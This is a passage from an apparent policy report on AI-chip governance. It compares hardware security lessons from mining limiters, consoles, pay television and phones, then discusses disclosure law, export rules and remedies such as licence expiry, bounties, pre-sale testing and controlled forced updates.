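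The comparison is weaker in other respects. The limiter had to recognise one kind of computation on a cheap consumer card, with no remote verifier and no legal backing. Thousands of small miners could share one tool, while the owners of large AI clusters are few and a regulator can find most of them. NVIDIA also lost little when the limiter failed, because it had already sold the cards. The signing mistake carries over best, since any vendor could repeat it. Vendors could prevent it with little effort by signing development builds with a key that sold chips reject.

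### Consoles, pay television and phones

Console makers have long had to defend their devices against the people who own them. In December 2010 the group fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same number in every PlayStation 3 software signature, when each signature needed a new random one. Anyone could therefore calculate Sony's private key from two signatures. In 2018 Kate Temkin and colleagues published a buffer overflow in the Nintendo Switch's boot ROM. The ROM was part of NVIDIA's Tegra chip, and neither NVIDIA nor Nintendo could fix it in consoles already sold.

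Microsoft did much better with the Xbox One, which kept pirates out for more than ten years after its launch in 2013. Its designers treated the person holding the console as the attacker. They also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to break into the rest of the system. So a mass-market device can resist attack for longer than an AI chip stays competitive. But a console pirate saves only the price of some games, and the Xbox One never had to withstand someone with $300 million at stake. Console makers also earn money from every game sold, so enforcement pays for itself, whereas a chip maker earns nothing extra when its customer obeys a governance rule.

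Pay-television companies could change their security after selling the equipment. In the months before 21 January 2001, the US satellite broadcaster DirecTV sent its receivers small pieces of code that looked harmless. On that day, a week before the Super Bowl, it used them to disable most of the hacked cards of one type. Later, pirates in many countries stopped breaking cards and instead connected many receivers over the internet to one genuine card, much as a hostile owner might forward a regulator's challenges to a genuine chip elsewhere. The broadcaster had the advantage of controlling the signal and being able to mail a cheap new card to every subscriber. Neither advantage carries over to a $30,000 accelerator, which keeps computing without a signal and whose root of trust nobody can replace by mail.

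Apple's defence against jailbreaks, which remove the iPhone's software restrictions, is easier to copy. Apple's server has to approve each installation of iOS for the individual phone, and it stops approving old versions soon after a new one comes out. But in July 2019, iOS 12.4 accidentally reopened a flaw that the previous release had closed. A public jailbreak followed within a month, and Apple closed the flaw again about a week later.

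That quick repair depended on the jailbreakers wanting an audience, because publishing their tools showed the vendor what to fix. A data-centre owner would keep the tool private, so vendors would probably be slower against that owner than the publicly known cases suggest. Most phone owners also want updates, because they fear thieves and spies.

### Disclosure law, access controls and export rules

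China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before there is a fix, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after one of the company's researchers reported the Log4j flaw to the software's developers without promptly telling the ministry.

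International disclosure embargoes include Chinese companies. The CERT Coordination Center notified the Chinese TPM maker Nations Technologies of the forged-attestation flaws on 20 April 2026. The center has not recorded whether the company's products are affected. If they are, and the company recognised this at once and obeyed the two-day rule, the Chinese government knew of the flaws by 22 April, 111 days before publication. US and European regulators had no equivalent right to know. Governance schemes could close that gap by including their own verifiers in such embargoes.

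In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking access controls on copyrighted works, including firmware. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time. The exemption for good-faith security research, renewed in October 2024, covers lawfully acquired devices but doesn't permit distributing tools for breaking the protection. A researcher can therefore examine a purchased accelerator and report the results, but publishing a working tool is riskier.

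Prosecutors could use the same law against some hostile owners. In 2022 a US court sentenced Gary Bowser to 40 months in prison for his part in a business that sold devices for hacking Nintendo consoles. But the law is a poor fit for chip governance, because forging an attestation may not involve access to any copyrighted work. It also has little force against an owner abroad.

Export rules affect who can look for flaws. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so an independent researcher there may have no lawful way to buy one, even though someone who buys from smugglers can have thousands. Researchers elsewhere can buy a chip if they can afford it, or rent one in a cloud without physical access to the hardware. Export rules interfere less with reporting flaws. US controls on hacking tools have exempted the exchange of technical information for vulnerability disclosure since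 2022, and published information is generally outside the export rules. However, sharing a vendor's unpublished chip designs with a foreign member of a test team may still need a licence.

### Remedies and what they cost

An operating licence that expires unless the chip installs an update keeps the owner from putting off a fix indefinitely. With a 30-day licence, an owner who refuses the fix loses the use of the chip within 30 days after the issuer stops renewing licences for the old version. The chip needs a clock that the owner can't turn back, and honest customers lose the use of their machines if the renewal service fails. The larger weakness is that altered firmware can ignore the licence, so expiry works only against known flaws that the owner has not yet exploited.

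Verifiers can refuse old firmware without any new chip function, provided the chip reports its firmware version reliably. This hurts owners who have no fix to install. If verifiers had begun refusing all TPMs affected by the 2025 out-of-bounds read 90 days after the flaw was published, the Dell PCs would have failed attestation for about eight months before Dell released the update. Other machines would have failed permanently. AMD (2026) plans no fix for one flaw in an older Athlon desktop series, and Intel warns that products past the end of their servicing period may get no more security updates.

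Starting the 90 days when each model's fix comes out would be fairer, but it would reward slow manufacturers, and a hostile company that builds its own servers might control the release date. A sounder rule would set one final date for everybody and accept other proof until then, such as an inspection or a test by the verifier. The Trusted Computing Group's comparison of a key's two names is one such test, and it works before any TPM has the update.

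Larger bounties would help even though the vendor can't outbid a state for every flaw. An owner can keep a flaw secret only while everyone who knows about it stays quiet, and a different researcher may find the same flaw and prefer to sell it legally. If a chip maker sold a million accelerators a year at $30,000 each, a levy of 0.1% would raise $30 million, enough for six awards of $5 million. The bounty programme would also have to reward attacks that need physical access and administrator rights, which ordinary programmes tend to undervalue.

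Vendors are poor judges of which bugs deserve a reward. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places the flaw outside AMD's threat model because the attack requires physical access. AMD fixed it anyway, though a company could reasonably have declined to. A verifier can check for the fix using a bit in the attestation report. Google at first refused Quarkslab a reward for the TPM errors, saying they did not affect its products, although it had repaired them in Chromium OS a month earlier. It paid after Quarkslab pointed this out.

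A vendor may also have a financial reason to hide flaws from the regulator. Reporting a ROM flaw could make a whole generation of chips unsaleable under a governance scheme, and the vendor's own customers would benefit from its silence. NVIDIA's conduct during the mining years hints at this conflict. In 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission case over its failure to tell investors how much miners had contributed to its sales in the 2018 financial year. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA released the unlimited driver on purpose. Still, a regulator should fund the bounties itself, choose the judges, and require vendors to report flaws to it within days.

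Adversarial testing before sale is the best use of money for ROM code, since the code cannot be fixed later. The testers should have source code, debug access and enough chips to destroy some, and should not depend on the vendor for their next contract. Testing takes a few months in a market where delays are expensive, and it creates a group of people who know the chip's weaknesses. It also has to continue after the sale, because a chip can pass and still be vulnerable, as the certified STMicroelectronics TPM with the timing leak showed.

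Open source lets outsiders join that work, but it also shows the owner every repair. The early Chromium OS fix illustrates the risk. A project can instead develop security fixes in private and publish them with the firmware, which DMTF's embargo allows, though registered companies see them first. Closed source delays attackers somewhat, but they still found a bug in the Switch's closed boot ROM. If a scheme has to withstand wealthy attackers, the extra reviewers are probably worth more than the delay. A vendor that won't publish its source could at least give it to the regulator's testers.

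Forced updates also carry risks for honest owners. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bad update to a root of trust could be worse, because the chip might not start far enough to accept a correction. Tom's Hardware's *AMD partners roll out new BIOS updates to patch TPM vulnerability* notes that some makers' fixes for the 2025 flaw cannot be rolled back. This stops a hostile owner from restoring the bug, but it also means an honest owner can't return to the earlier version if the update introduces a new fault.

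A vendor that can force updates could also use them to disable a customer's chips, and so could anyone who stole its signing keys. Foreign buyers already suspect this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator, which NVIDIA denied building. Caliptra's second signature, from the owner, would let customers block an update they distrust, but it would also let a hostile owner block any update. A reasonable compromise is to set a deadline for each update and let owners choose when to install it before then. The vendor would update a small share of chips first, every owner would have a few weeks to test the release, and a public log would list each signed version so that nobody could be sent a different version unnoticed.
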